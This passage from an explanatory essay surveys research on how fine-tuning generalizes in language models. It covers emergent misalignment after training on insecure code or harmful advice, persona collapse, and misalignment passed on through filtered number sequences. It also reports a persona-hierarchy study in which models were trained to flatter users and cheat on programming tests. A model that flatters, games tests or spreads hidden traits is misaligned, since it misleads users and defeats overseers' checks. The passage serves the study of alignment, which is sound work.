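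They also rewrote the training data in another format while keeping the content the same, turning medical advice into code and insecure code into advice. Misconduct fell by an average of 52.5%. An inference about the speaker's character based only on meaning shouldn't depend so much on format.

Several other results also show that the spread is uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, predicted 22% to 52% of the variation in alignment scores from the model's activity before fine-tuning. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful responses in medicine, finance and sports, crossed with four tasks: advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing. Misconduct spread more readily to a new subject than to a new task, so a model trained to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a harmful summary of a medical text.

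These findings rule out a complete switch, but they are compatible with a weaker form of selection, in which a trait the model already has becomes stronger mainly in situations that resemble the training data. People also show some traits more in some situations than in others.

Harmful fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to play characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a moral questionnaire in the role of 100 different people. GPT-4o gave the most extreme rating on the scale 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Its answers in a given role also became less consistent. Selecting a different character would not explain these changes if the model's ability to play the others were intact. Some of the damage comes from fine-tuning on code of any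 kind, since extreme ratings also rose after training on secure code.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the misconduct-related features of four models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make the models misbehave, but fine-tuning on requests and responses that another model had generated from the same material did. Even if misconduct comes from fictional villains, training a model on text about them evidently has a different effect from training it to respond as one.

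The speed at which the misconduct disappears is weaker evidence that the model selects an existing norm than it first seemed. Wang and colleagues removed the misconduct with 200 harmless examples, which looks more like switching back to a known character than relearning every norm. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports an almost immediate recovery at first, but traces it largely to a difference in response length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

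The clearest case of learning without abstraction involves examples that express no norm. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it generate sequences of numbers, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. Comparing the sequences by the roles their parts play could not reveal a rule about harming people, because the sequences don't describe people or harm. Fine-tuning can therefore change a model's conduct even when the examples contain no norm to abstract, though models may still abstract norms from other demonstrations.

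### How the training context affects the spread

Before each demonstration, a developer usually places a system prompt, a standing instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant" or a description of a character. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, asked why only some behavior learned under one prompt spreads to others. They propose that a model has a default character, which influences its behavior under every prompt, and local characters that particular prompts bring out. If so, learned behavior should spread widely when training changes the default character rather than only a local one.

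To test this, they fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, under 15 system prompts. They taught four kinds of behavior: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user and cheating on programming tests. This gave 120 fine-tuned models. For each one, they calculated

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Qwen trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned them in 56% of responses under that prompt and 39% under others, a gap of about 17 points.

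Before the training, they had also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its state with no added system prompt. Narrowness tended to rise with this distance (the average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama), so lessons learned close to the default character spread further. The paper's abstract mistakenly states that narrowness rises with *similarity* to the default, but its results and conclusion consistently show that it rises with distance.

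A correlation could arise because unusual prompts are easier to recognize, so Zhao and colleagues changed the distance themselves. Before teaching the behavior, they used ordinary web text to train the model to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default. The table shows how narrowly the model then learned the behavior under the mentor prompt.

| Earlier training | Goblins | Flattery | Cheating |
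|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor matched to the default | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor matched to one of three other characters | 55.0 to 60.4 | 11.3 to 14.0 | 7.4 to 11.6 |
| Two unrelated characters matched to each other | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Matching the mentor to the default character made all three kinds of behavior spread more widely. For flattery, some of the change may come from any training of this kind, because matching two unrelated characters also reduced narrowness by nine points. For cheating, matching the unrelated characters increased narrowness, so there is stronger evidence that the default character matters.

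They could also mostly limit a learned behavior to the prompt used in training. When they penalized Qwen for changing its default responses, it mentioned goblins in only 4.5% of responses under other prompts, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 61%. In reinforcement learning on programming problems, a similar penalty reduced cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2%.

These results support something between selection and learning from scratch. Pretraining text probably doesn't contain a character who brings up goblins in answer to all sorts of questions, so the model is unlikely to have selected one ready-made. It seems to have attached a new habit to a character it already had. However, models may not learn norms the way they learn to mention goblins. The experiments also varied only fixed system prompts, whereas in a conversation, what the user says can gradually establish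 a character.

The system prompt could matter as much as the cases for the privacy norm. If the prompt in every demonstration tells the assistant it is an old-fashioned clinic receptionist, the assistant may keep secrets only in that role. The same demonstrations under an ordinary prompt would probably influence the payroll assistant more. A developer who varied the patients, callers and topics but kept the receptionist prompt would miss the prompt's effect.

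### What a value's name leaves out

A developer who trains a model on one value also needs to know which other values the training will affect. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 49 of the values, one at a time, using two methods. They then tested every fine-tuned model on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflicted.

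Their score compares a, how well the model followed a value before training, with a′, how well it did so afterward:

score = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the model improved
score = (a′ − a) / a if it got worse

For instance, if training on honesty raised a model's fairness score from 0.6 to 0.7, it closed a quarter of the remaining gap, giving +0.25. A fall from 0.6 to 0.45 would give −0.25. The results form a matrix with a row for each trained value and a column for each tested one.

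The researchers then tried to predict the matrix without using the trained models. One method used a program to measure how similar the values' written descriptions were in meaning. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the actual effects. Other methods used examples of responses that supported or opposed each value. The best of these compared the model's internal activity on the two kinds of response, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.45.

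Such methods could score at most about 0.89, because they assume that similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on one value can promote another more than the reverse. A correlation of 0.45 is therefore useful but leaves much unexplained.

The examples themselves account for some of the improvement. When Liu and colleagues ran the same text-comparison program on the example responses instead of the descriptions, its predictions improved substantially but were still worse than those based on internal activity. Examples of a model following a value are evidently more informative than a definition of that value.

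A second experiment supports this. The researchers trained models on 64 sets of six values, then inserted a contrary response into the conversation to test whether each model stuck to its values. Models did so better when their values had similar internal activity, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the descriptions of the values did not reliably predict the result.

Meaning has some effect on how fine-tuning spreads. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on liberal or conservative conversations shifted a model's answers less on questions further in meaning from the training topics. A value's description may just be too short and abstract to capture what matters. Liu and colleagues' scenarios also forced a choice between two values, so the scores partly reflect which value the model prioritizes. A model might behave differently when it could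 honor both.

The internal similarities existed before the training whose results they helped predict, which fits the idea that fine-tuning works on traits a model already connects. But this doesn't rule out abstraction, since a learner that builds a new schema must also start from its existing representations.

Choosing demonstrations by the meaning of a value's name can easily go wrong, because training a model on one value may change another that sounds unrelated and hardly affect one that sounds similar. For example, Liu and colleagues cite research in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Before training a model on the privacy norm, a developer could write responses that respect and violate it, do the same for values such as honesty and helpfulness, and compare the model's internal activity on these responses. The comparison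 would suggest which side effects to look for first, but the developer would still have to test the trained model on all of those values.
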